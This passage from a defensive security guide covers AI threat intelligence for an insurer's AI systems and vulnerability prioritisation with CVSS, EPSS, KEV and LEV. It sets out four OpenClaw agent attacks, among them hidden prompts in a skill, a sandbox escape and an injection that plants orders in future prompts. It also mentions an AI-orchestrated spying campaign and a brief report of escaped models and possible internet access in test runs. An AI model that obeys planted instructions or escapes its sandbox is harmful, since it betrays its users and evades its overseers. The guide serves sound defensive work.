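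That default needs adjusting for each system. MITRE rates the theft of data through an agent's tools as Realized, but the technique is less urgent for the insurer's claims assistant, which cannot send anything out. A laboratory guarding its most valuable model should take some techniques rated Feasible seriously, because a state agency has the resources to develop them.

The rating also depends on victims noticing an attack and reporting it. Use of a stolen password tends to leave a login record, whereas a backdoor may cause no symptoms until someone uses the trigger. A low rating is therefore less reassuring for a stealthy technique than for one that is easy to detect. Ratings can also go out of date quickly, since an attacker may copy a public demonstration within days.

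### Indicators for models and data

A scanner needs an indicator of compromise to search for a known attack. Krawczyk and colleagues give real examples from malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets.

| Indicator | Example | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | 1733506c…1285db1f, for a malicious model file | The same file under any name | The attacker changes one byte |
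| Repository name | glockr1/ballr7 | New downloads, and old ones in the logs | The attacker opens another account |
| Network address | An address linked to the malicious files | A machine that is contacting the attacker | The attacker moves, and someone else gets the address |
| Altered weights | A model file whose hash differs from the publisher's | Tampering after publication | The publisher's own file was malicious |

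The first three indicators come from lists of known bad things. The check for altered weights instead compares a file with a version known to be good, using the hashes that the insurer stored when it approved the model. It can therefore catch an attack that nobody has reported.

Network addresses need the most care. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an example from the security company NSFOCUS, which investigated nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user and looked up four addresses. The last recorded attack involving one address was in December 2019. Two had no recorded attacks, and one of those belonged to Sri Lanka's education and research network. An organisation that blocks every address on such a list will eventually block someone innocent. Each address should have an expiry date and a record of why it is on the list.

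The wording of a known prompt injection can also serve as an indicator, although an attacker can keep rephrasing it. Collections of such text are more useful for testing filters, but their quality varies greatly. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an evaluation by HiddenLayer, an AI security company, that advises against one collection of 602,000 examples, which has no labels and covers a narrow range of attacks. HiddenLayer recommends another with 5,000 examples, about 60% of them harmless, so testers can also measure how often a filter blocks ordinary text.

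### Matching files that are similar but not identical

Similarity hashing is meant to catch files that an attacker has altered slightly to evade a list of ordinary hashes. It gives similar files similar codes, and the scanner measures how far apart two codes are.

One measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes of equal length differ. Suppose a known malicious model has the code 10110010. A new file with the code 10100011 differs from it in the fourth and eighth positions, so the distance is 2. An unrelated file with the code 01011100 is at distance 6. A scanner set to flag anything within a distance of 2 would flag the new file but not the unrelated one.

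Real codes have to be much longer than eight bits. Of the 256 possible eight-bit codes, 37 are within a distance of 2 of the malicious one: the code itself, 8 that differ in one position and 28 that differ in two. About 14% of random codes would therefore raise a false alarm. With 64-bit codes and a threshold of 16, the same proportion of the code's length, only about one random code in 26,000 would.

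Several methods can produce the codes. In deep hashing, software extracts features such as a model's weights, its architecture or a numerical summary of a dataset, and a trained neural network turns them into a short binary code. Semantic consistency hashing is a newer variant designed to keep the code stable when the input changes slightly. TLSH and LZJD come from malware analysis and summarise a file's contents directly. Fuzzy hashing, also used on malware, looks for partial matches between files.

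Malware analysts have used TLSH and similar methods to search and group large collections of files, but all of these methods are still only proposals for AI models. Krawczyk and colleagues leave the design and testing of AI-specific indicators to future research, and none of the hashing studies they cite tested a method on model weights or training datasets.

The methods probably will not transfer easily, because thousands of honest developers fine-tune the same few popular models and end up with very similar weights. A copy with a backdoor may be closer to the clean original than two honest developers' versions are to each other. A small distance between two models is therefore evidence that they share an ancestor, but not much evidence of whether either is malicious. Similarity hashing seems more promising for harmful code inside a model file, which is closer to what malware analysts already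 study.

For now, the insurer can block exact matches automatically. It should examine similarity matches on an isolated machine.

### What four attacks on OpenClaw had in common

Indicators identify particular files or addresses. Defenders can learn more from techniques, because attackers find it harder to change how they work. MITRE (2026) showed this with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer without continuous supervision. MITRE's team examined four cases from ten days in January and February.

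| Case | How the attacker gets in | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels, 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw interfaces are open to the internet | The attacker reads credentials from a settings file, then gets full control of the agent's container through chat |
| Poisoned skill, 26 January | An add-on in a public registry contains a hidden prompt | The agent runs the attacker's code on the user's machine |
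| One-click takeover, 1 February | The user opens a malicious link | The link changes the agent's settings, the agent leaves its sandbox, and the attacker can run commands on the computer |
| Remote control, 3 February | The agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction | The agent runs a script that plants instructions in its future prompts, and the attacker sends new orders from a server |

Security researchers found or demonstrated all four. In the poisoned-skill case they also exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the add-on look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The flaw behind the one-click takeover is CVE-2026-25253.

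MITRE broke each case into steps, matched each step to an ATLAS technique and drew all the steps on one graph. Shared techniques appear on the graph as points that several attack routes pass through. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques". Blocking one interrupts several attacks, including future ones that use the same step. MITRE also identified seven techniques new to ATLAS.

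Three steps recurred in the attacks. Attackers injected prompts, either directly or through text that the agent read. They got the agent to use its tools, and they changed its settings, for example to turn off user confirmation.

Filters cannot reliably stop prompt injection, so controlling an agent's use of tools is a better defence. MITRE recommends restricting which tools an agent can use while it handles untrusted data, limiting the tools' permissions and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. An agent's memory needs similar controls. OpenClaw, for example, stored web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons together, with no record of which to trust and no expiry date.

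In February, MITRE listed the mitigation for changes to settings as "Still Under Investigation". One precaution is to store the settings where the agent has no write permission, so that only an administrator can turn off confirmation. This would not have fixed the exposed control panels, which their owners needed to take off the internet.

The word "likeliest" in Sundar's title is too strong, because the investigation is better evidence of how an agent can fail than of what criminals usually do. MITRE uses a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, and found that attackers or testers had already used all the techniques elsewhere. But four cases are very few, and researchers look for new attacks that make good demonstrations. A criminal who finds an open control panel may just take the credentials and leave.

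The insurer's analyst can still act on the report. She can search staff laptops for OpenClaw, including unapproved copies, and check whether any are reachable from the internet. She can also ask the developers of the claims assistant whether a letter could change the assistant's settings, and if they are unsure, a tester can find out in an afternoon.

### Judging how dangerous an attacker is

Analysts have traditionally ranked attackers by technical skill and by the range of techniques they use. Guru and colleagues tested whether that still works when attackers use AI. They took 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched each account's activity to techniques in ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

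They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding three elements: the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these instead of multiplying them so that one missing element would not reduce the score to zero. For instance, someone who writes working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score.

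Skill was a weak guide to the rest of an account's score, with a correlation of only 0.28. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. In a simple linear model, correlations of this size account for less than 8% of the differences in score between accounts. The median account used the model for 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues note might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years ago. It made no detectable difference whether someone used the chat window, a coding agent or direct programming access.

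How people used the model was more informative. Most used it for preparation, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move laterally inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Stealing credentials from compromised machines was also much more common among the highest-risk accounts.

The most dangerous group in the data, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model run ordinary hacking tools, choose its next steps and carry out many stages of a spying campaign by itself. Guru and colleagues therefore recommend looking at orchestration, meaning how far an attacker has automated the links between steps.

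These results are weakened because Anthropic both designed the score and judged the accounts, and because a person who uses a model inside a victim's network will tend to score higher for impact almost by definition. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The data includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it misses attackers who run an open model on their own computers. Still, the low correlation with skill is hard to dismiss, because Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before measuring the correlation.

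The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

When the insurer's analyst reads about a criminal group, she should therefore look for signs that it uses AI after breaking in, and for signs of automation. These are more informative than a long list of techniques. She may have to record automation in a separate field, because in June ATT&CK had no identifiers for an AI that directs a whole attack or changes its plan without human help. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes a new version, released on 13 October, that adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and a case of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Analysts who use older mappings should update them.

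### Sharing with other organisations

A claimant who hides an instruction in a letter to one insurer may well send it to others. If the first insurer shares the wording, the rest can search their own letters for it. The first insurer can also share the ATLAS technique, any hashes or addresses, and which control stopped the attack, but it should leave out customers' names and medical details. Many organisations mark such reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colour labels to show how widely recipients may share the information.

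CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains to developers, suppliers and users of AI what to report about an incident or vulnerability and how CISA will use the information. Participation is voluntary. The playbook's checklists of what to record during an incident are useful even to companies that never contact CISA. MITRE runs a separate scheme for reporting AI incidents, through which analysts can also propose new ATLAS case studies.

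Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that collects warnings and passes them on. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. An AI centre could notice that a bank and a hospital had received the same poisoned model, which separate industry ISACs might miss. It would need members willing to admit that their systems had failed. The insurer should confirm that such a centre is accepting members before relying on it, and report through its own industry's ISAC in the meantime.

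Lawyers often object to sharing threat information because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit, or competitors who exchange information could face an antitrust complaint. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", but separate from the agency CISA) reduces these risks for companies that share threat information in the way it prescribes, which includes removing irrelevant personal details first. Congress passed the Act before companies used language models, so it is worth asking a lawyer whether a malicious prompt or a poisoned record counts as a threat indicator under it.

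The protection has been unreliable. It lapsed during the government shutdown in 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A short-term bill would move the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long renewal has stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

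On 8 December the House introduced another short-term spending bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) adds that Paul is about to leave the chair, which may make a longer renewal easier. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who considers repeated short renewals counterproductive. A company is unlikely to build an automated exchange that relies on a protection that may last only three months.

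If the Act lapsed, companies could still share information legally, but they would lose its special protection and have to rely on ordinary law and their own contracts. An organisation that shares information in the US can prepare by deciding now what it would still send during a lapse. File hashes and the text of a malicious prompt carry little legal risk once personal details are removed. A full account of a breach carries much more, and a lawyer should probably read it before the organisation shares it, even while the Act is in force.

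## Predicting which weaknesses attackers will use

Most threat intelligence describes attacks that have already happened. Vendors also sell "predictive" intelligence, which can be anything from a tested statistical model to one person's opinion about next year. Nobody can check a claim that attacks on AI agents will "surge" unless the vendor defines an attack and a surge. A testable forecast needs a defined event, a time window, a probability and a later check of the outcome. For example, an analyst gives a 10% probability that attackers will exploit a certain flaw within 30 days, then checks on day 31 whether they did.

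A single result proves little, since events with a probability of 10% do sometimes happen, so the check has to cover many forecasts. If a vendor gave 1,000 flaws a probability of 10% each, attackers should have exploited about 100 of them. If they exploited only 30, the probabilities were badly calibrated, although the vendor may still have put the flaws in the right order. The right order is mostly what a team needs if it has time to fix fifty flaws, but a team that uses the probabilities to estimate losses needs good calibration too. Before paying for predictions, the insurer should ask to see all of last year's, because a list of the attacks a vendor foresaw leaves out its false alarms.

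Forecasting is most advanced for software vulnerabilities because there are many of them, they have common identifiers, and sensors on many networks record attempts to exploit them. A model can therefore make hundreds of thousands of forecasts a day, and its developers can check their accuracy a month later.

### Severity, probability and known exploitation

| | What it provides | What it leaves out |
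|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone is likely to exploit the flaw |
| EPSS | The probability of exploitation activity in the next 30 days | The damage, and the organisation's own defences |
| KEV | A list of flaws that attackers have exploited | Exploitation that CISA does not know about or that falls outside the list's scope |

An assessor produces a CVSS score by answering a fixed set of questions. Some are about how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, and whether it needs special conditions, a login or a user's help. Others are about the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formulas. In version 3, a flaw with the worst answer to every question gets 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 for ease of attack and 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³)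 = 5.87 for damage. The total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8. Only flaws that let an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component can score higher, so many serious flaws share a score of 9.8.

EPSS comes from FIRST, an international association of security teams. The first version used 16 variables and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict exploitation in the year after a flaw's publication, according to Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. Later versions use machine learning and many more variables, about 1,500 in version 3. In outline, the process works like this:

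1. The developers collect facts about each CVE, such as the product's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS answers, mentions online and whether exploit code is public.
2. Security companies with sensors on their customers' networks report which CVEs somebody tried to exploit, and when.
3. A training program learns which facts tend to go with exploitation activity.
4. The finished model gives every published CVE a new probability each day.

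The developers of EPSS deliberately exclude past exploitation of a flaw from the model's inputs. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST paper, Mell and Spring (2025) quote the developers' explanation that sensors can show that exploitation happened but never that it did not. When the developers did include past exploitation, the model learned to give very low scores to nearly all flaws without a record of it, and so reacted to attacks instead of predicting them. Without this input, EPSS can give a low score to a flaw that attackers are known to be using. FIRST itself advises letting evidence of exploitation override the score.

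"Activity" means attempts, successful or not. The probability is for an attempt anywhere that the sensors can detect, so a score of 0.10 does not mean that the insurer has a 10% chance of being attacked through that flaw.

CISA started the KEV catalogue in November 2021. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE, matter to the US government or critical infrastructure, and have a fix or workaround. Federal agencies must then deal with it by a deadline, usually within two weeks. In December 2024 the catalogue listed 1,228 of about 260,000 CVEs.

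### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures show how well a method selects flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the method selected. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploited. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 open flaws and fixes 100 of them. Attackers later exploit 20 of the 1,000, including 12 that the insurer fixed. Coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and efficiency is 12 out of 100, or 12%. Fixing all 1,000 would give 100% coverage but only 2% efficiency.

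In *Introducing EPSS v4*, Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, compares version 4 with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. It reports that the rule selected 50.7% of all scored CVEs, with 74.6% coverage and about 6% efficiency. EPSS reached roughly the same coverage by selecting 6% of CVEs, with 47% efficiency.

EPSS version 5 followed on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* scores each version on how well it ranks exploited flaws above the others. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.025. On the same data from May, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. This 23% increase is a clear improvement in ranking, but it does not mean that a team would catch 23% more of the exploited flaws. The company also refined the calibration but gave no figures for it. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement because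 the model and its training data are not public.

### A test with a fixed number of places

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, independently tested version 4 on a problem closer to the one security teams face: a hypothetical team can examine only 5% of new flaws. They took CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed their CVSS and EPSS scores as of 30 days after publication. They removed flaws that CISA had already listed in KEV, then used each method to select 1,919 of the remaining 38,368 CVEs. They counted how many of each method's selections CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days. They repeated the test for the first quarter of 2026, selecting 758 of 15,141 CVEs.

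CISA later listed 40 of the 2025 flaws. The EPSS selection contained 16 of them and the CVSS selection 5, while a random selection would have contained about 2. Neither EPSS nor CVSS selected the other 21. The result for early 2026 is less clear. Of 11 flaws that CISA listed, CVSS selected 4 and EPSS 3, and 6 were in neither selection.

| Period | Places | EPSS | CVSS | Possible CVSS range, depending on ties |
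|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (40 later listed) | 384 (1%) | 8 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| | 1,919 (5%) | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| | 3,837 (10%) | 20 | 9 | 3 to 9 |
| Early 2026 (11 later listed) | 152 (1%) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | 758 (5%) | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| | 1,515 (10%) | 3 | 5 | 1 to 5 |

The last column gives a range because so many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored higher, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places in order of publication, oldest first, but the score gives no reason to prefer one tied flaw to another. Three of the later KEV entries scored above 9.8 and six scored exactly 9.8. CVSS could therefore have selected anywhere from 3 to 9 of them, depending on how ties were broken, and even 9 would have been a worse result than that of EPSS.

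In early 2026, the rule for breaking ties in CVSS scores decided which method did better. One later entry scored above 9.8, and four were among 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8 for 589 places. Taking the oldest first filled those places with flaws published by 11 February. These included three of the four, giving CVSS a total of 4, against 3 for EPSS. The fourth was published on 11 March. A random choice among the tied flaws would have given CVSS 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than EPSS. Ties hardly affect EPSS because its scores have many more decimal places. With only 11 outcomes in total, the quarter is weak evidence for either method.

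The CVSS results also depend on who assigned the scores. Software makers and other outside bodies supplied most of them in both periods. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used only scores from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the CVSS selection contained 1 of the 40 later entries in 2025 and none in 2026. Scores can also change after publication. One flaw had a score of 9.9 from an outside body in its first week, then 8.8 once the NVD had assessed it, which took it out of the CVSS selection. Its EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638 in the same three weeks, and CISA listed it in March.

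The study's figures for EPSS look far worse than the developer's, mainly because the two count different events. Efficiency was 0.8%, against 47% in the developer's comparison, though both concern version 4. The developer counts any attempt on any CVE, and attackers keep trying old flaws for years. Decoy systems recorded attempts on flaws from 2017 and 2018 in the first week of September 2026, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. Such continued attempts are fairly easy to predict. Martinuz and Ceravolo ask which recent flaws with no known exploitation CISA will list later, which is much harder to predict and probably more useful to a team deciding what to fix this week.

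A comparable test of version 5 needs scores from after its release in June, followed by 180 days of outcomes, so even the first forecasts cannot be evaluated before mid-December.

### Why KEV is an imperfect way to keep score

Attackers may have exploited a flaw that is not in KEV. CISA may not know about the exploitation, the software may not matter to the US government, or there may be no fix yet. The date in the catalogue is the date of listing, and exploitation may have begun weeks earlier. CISA updates the list by hand, mostly on US working days, and *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that this can delay a listing by two or three days. EPSS was built to forecast exploitation attempts within 30 days, so testing it against KEV listings within 180 days measures its performance on a different task.

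The test also leaves out the flaws that attackers use fastest. CISA listed 70 of the 2025 flaws within seven days of publication and 92 within thirty, compared with 40 in the next 180 days. When the imaginary team drew up its list, CISA had already published about 70% of the entries it would make in the whole period. For those flaws, the team needed to check KEV daily more than it needed a forecast.

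*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 20% of the KEV entries it studied had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. A threshold of 0.5 is too strict a test, because attackers exploit so few flaws that a well-calibrated model should rarely give any of them more than 50%. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's study, a score of 0.035 was enough to rank in the top 5%. A better criticism is that more than 22% of the entries had no EPSS score at all before attackers exploited them, as Hellsten and colleagues report from the same research.

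### Estimating past exploitation

An old flaw may have had a low EPSS score every month for two years, but low probabilities add up. Mell and Spring use this to estimate the probability that somebody has already observed exploitation of a flaw. They call the measure LEV, for likely exploited vulnerabilities. It divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into windows of 30 days and takes the score on the first day of each:

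LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁ × w₁/30) × (1 − p₂ × w₂/30) × … × (1 − pₙ × wₙ/30)

Here p is the EPSS score and w is the length of the window in days. It is 30 for every window except the last, which may be shorter. Each bracket is the probability that nobody observed exploitation in that window. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that nobody observed it in any window, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that somebody did.

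The paper's example is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress. Over 20 windows its score was zero three times, 0.05 eight times, 0.06 four times, and once each 0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16. (The last 0.06 is a score of 0.08 adjusted for a window of only 21 days.) The calculation is:

1 − 0.95⁸ × 0.94⁴ × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.84 = 0.70

No single score was above 0.16, but the calculated probability that attackers have already exploited the flaw is 70%, the same figure as in the paper. If the insurer finds this flaw on an old server, it should check the logs for signs of a break-in as well as installing the update.

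The "≥" is needed because EPSS does not account for past exploitation and so tends to score exploited flaws too low. But the result is a true minimum only if the scores are otherwise accurate. If every score in the example were twice what it should be, the correct answer would be 0.44. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the margin of error is unknown, because testing the measure would require exploitation records that are not public. LEV also cannot replace KEV, because a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 included no more than 60% of the KEV entries. It is probably most useful for finding gaps in KEV, by prompting someone to investigate flaws with a very high LEV that CISA has not listed.

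### The surge of 2026

The number of flaws to rank has more than doubled in a year. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, and another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. In September, experts were projecting 96,000 CVEs for the whole of 2026, but both counts had passed that by mid-November.

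VulnCheck puts the share of published flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before. Because the number of published flaws has doubled, that steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. However, Zero Day Clock does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of published ones, partly because more organisations may now issue CVE identifiers, which would raise the number of published flaws without any change in attackers' behaviour. Estimates also vary greatly depending on how exploitation is defined.

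| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 12,000 a month | CVEs of any age that somebody tried to exploit, in the data behind EPSS version 4 |
| About 1.4% of CVEs | Flaws that VulnCheck considers exploited |
| 141 from January to August 2026 | Flaws that Google saw both disclosed and exploited in that period, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| 132 of 38,460 CVEs, or 0.3% | Flaws in the 2025 group that CISA listed within 210 days of publication |

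The Google figures are from Greig (2026), in *Google*, which also describes a flaw that an AI agent found in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

Repairs are not keeping up with discovery. The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use AI to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws in its dashboard for 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, some without review, and maintainers had patched 629. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the bottleneck is the human work of checking findings.

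VulnCheck's harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates. It also notes that maintainers of the widely used program curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related scanning service. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and found it partly justified and partly a misreading. Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Slow repair does not necessarily mean many attacks. VulnCheck knows of two exploited CVEs among the 442 it attributes to Anthropic.

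Most findings in the backlog have no CVE yet, so EPSS gives them no score, and companies that run the software do not know about them. An attacker with a similar AI model could find the same flaws independently.

### Does prediction become more or less useful?

The surge makes choosing well more valuable. If the number of flaws doubles and the security team does not grow, the share it can examine halves. A team that can check only a few flaws gains the most from checking the right ones, because the top of the EPSS ranking is the most useful part. In the 2025 results, one in 48 of the first 384 flaws in the ranking was later added to KEV, compared with one in 192 of the next 1,535 and one in 480 of the 1,918 after that.

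However, exploitation may become harder to predict. Writing a working exploit used to take skill and time, so attackers concentrated on relatively few flaws, and published exploit code was a useful sign of which ones. Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, built a team of AI agents that triggered or exploited about 68% of 603 known flaws at a cost of $1.50 each. The success rate was about the same whether a flaw's EPSS or CVSS score was high or low. If attackers can exploit almost any flaw cheaply, models trained on attacks from when exploits took more skill and time will become less reliable. Published exploit code is also becoming a noisier signal. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, found that fake exploit code written by AI is now common for high-profile flaws, and EPSS uses public exploit code as one of its inputs.

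Even a good forecast is no use to an organisation that repairs weaknesses monthly if attackers arrive on the fourth day. If AI also makes updates much easier to test and install, an organisation could install them all without ranking them first.

Shaikh's result is limited, though, because the agents attacked small applications built to contain the vulnerable code, without the defences of a real network, and the test left out memory-corruption flaws in languages such as C. It shows that a flaw's score is a poor guide to whether someone *could* exploit it. Attackers also care how many victims run the software, whether they can reach it from the internet and what they would gain, even when exploits are cheap. So far the evidence suggests that AI has helped people more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited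 in the Wild* that VulnCheck's July data showed attackers exploiting about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered.

Prediction seems to be becoming less useful for new flaws in systems that face the internet and more useful for almost everything else. The insurer should update its exposed systems within days, whatever a flaw's score. For the thousands of flaws on internal machines, where each update needs testing and may interrupt work, a ranking is more useful than it was a year ago. This may not last, because a model that retrains on recent attacks can adapt to gradual change but may lag badly behind a sudden one.

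### Weaknesses that have no score

EPSS's biggest limitation for AI security is that it covers only flaws with a CVE. A CVE identifies a flaw in a product, usually one that many organisations use. Sensors can therefore detect the same attack in thousands of places, which provides the model's training data. Only the insurer uses its claims assistant. If a letter can mislead the assistant, or its account has too many permissions, nobody will publish a CVE for the flaw and no sensor network will count attempts to exploit it.

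| Weakness at the insurer | CVE? | What can help instead |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the software library that loads the fraud model | Yes, once someone reports it | EPSS and KEV are enough |
| A hidden instruction in a letter that misleads the claims assistant | No | Attack tests on this assistant |
| Poisoned records in the fraud model's training data | No | A scenario estimate based on who could alter the data |
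| An assistant with a senior handler's permissions | No | A comparison of its permissions with its logs |

A flaw in a publicly released AI agent can get a CVE, as the one behind the one-click takeover of OpenClaw did. But the exposed OpenClaw control panels were their owners' mistake, so a scanner that looks only for known CVEs would have missed them. An organisation can therefore have a vulnerability report with no high scores and still run an AI system that anyone can take over by email.

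One substitute is a scenario estimate, which has the same four parts as other forecasts but is based on judgement and local tests. The insurer might estimate the probability that, in the next 12 months, a hidden instruction in a letter will produce a false payment that a handler approves. Suppose staff guess that ten malicious letters will arrive in a year. In tests, 2% of such letters produce a false draft, and handlers miss 20% of the false drafts that the security team plants. Each letter then has a 0.4% chance of causing a false payment, and the probability of at least one in the year is 1 − 0.996^10, or about 4%.

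The number of malicious letters the insurer receives each year is little better than a guess. The risk would be 0.4% with one letter and 18% with fifty, so an honest estimate would give that whole range. The calculation is still useful because it shows which improvements help regardless of the number of letters. If better screens and training cut the share of drafts that handlers miss from 20% to 5%, the risk falls to about a quarter of what it was.

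The 2% in this example comes from red-team testing, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission. Such tests measure how often an attack works once someone tries it, but they cannot show how often anyone will try. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, and it applies only to attacks like the ones the testers used.

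The ATLAS maturity ratings are a rough guide to the number of attempts, but turning "Realized" into a figure such as 30% would be false precision.

Scenario estimates are also hard to check. An insurer that makes a dozen a year, most of them below 5%, may need a decade to tell whether they were accurate. It can assess its forecasters sooner by having them also predict monthly events, such as how many planted drafts handlers will miss or how many staff will report a suspicious message. Good results would not prove that they can judge rare attacks, but forecasters who are badly wrong about the monthly events should not be trusted to judge the rare ones.

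## Combining the three functions in one process

The insurer estimated the risk of a false payment by combining an analyst's guess of how many malicious letters would arrive with the security team's measurement of how often such letters succeed. To estimate the harm from a data leak, it would also need its data officer to say whose records the assistant can read. Most decisions about AI security need all three kinds of knowledge, so the people who have that knowledge need a routine for sharing it.

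### What each group tells the others

Data governance staff use labels to tell the security team which data is sensitive. A label helps only if it corresponds to a setting an engineer can enforce, such as "injury-claims staff may read this file and no AI agent may", rather than a general instruction such as "handle with care".

The security team tells the analyst which systems read text from outsiders, what those systems can do, and which controls failed their latest test. Few teams like to share their failures, but without this information the analyst will rank threats as if every control worked.

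The analyst tells both groups specifically what to change, such as "stop the invoice assistant from emailing outside addresses by noon", rather than only warning them that "prompt injection is increasing". Both groups then report what they did, or why they did nothing, so that the analyst can tell whether the insurer is still open to the attack.

For example, in July 2026, news of OpenAI's escaped models led Anthropic to search its own test logs. On the first day, it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations.

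Four shared records hold most of the information the three groups need: the inventory, the provenance ledger, a list of current permissions and network routes, and a list of agreed actions, each with a name and a date. One group maintains each record, and all three can read it. A program should produce the permissions list from the live systems, because a list typed by hand shows only what somebody intended. Each AI system also needs one identifier that appears in every record and in the logs. If the same system is "claims assistant" in the inventory and "svc-0417" in the logs, somebody will have to match the names by hand during an emergency.

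A short weekly meeting is enough for most organisations. The analyst, a security engineer and someone from data governance discuss only the new, overdue or finished items on the action list. Every three months the system owners join them to remove unused permissions and rewrite the analyst's questions. An urgent warning should not wait for either meeting.

### Events that force a review

A yearly review will miss most changes to an AI system. Four events should trigger a review whenever they happen.

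| Event | Who notices | What they check | What waits for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The owner, from the supplier's notice or a daily check of the version number | Whether the system still passes its attack tests and does its ordinary work | The switch to the new version |
| New data source | Data governance staff, when someone asks to connect it | Who can change the source, how sensitive it is, and who may see it | The connection |
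| New tool | The security team, when someone asks for a credential | What the system could do with this tool and all its others together | The credential |
| New attack method | The analyst | Which systems it could work on, and which control would stop it | Nothing, since the security team can restrict a system first and review it afterwards |

New tools deserve the most scrutiny because the danger often comes from combining them with access the system already has. An assistant that reads customers' files and letters from strangers is fairly safe from data theft while it can't send anything out. A request six months later to connect it to a shared calendar will look trivial, and a reviewer who considers only the calendar will approve it, even though it gives the assistant a way to send data out.

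Reviews can also become too frequent to take seriously. If each of the insurer's 40 systems gets a new model version every month, that makes 480 reviews a year. Most should be automatic. A program runs the stored tests on the new version, and a person looks only if the results are worse than before.

### One warning and forty systems

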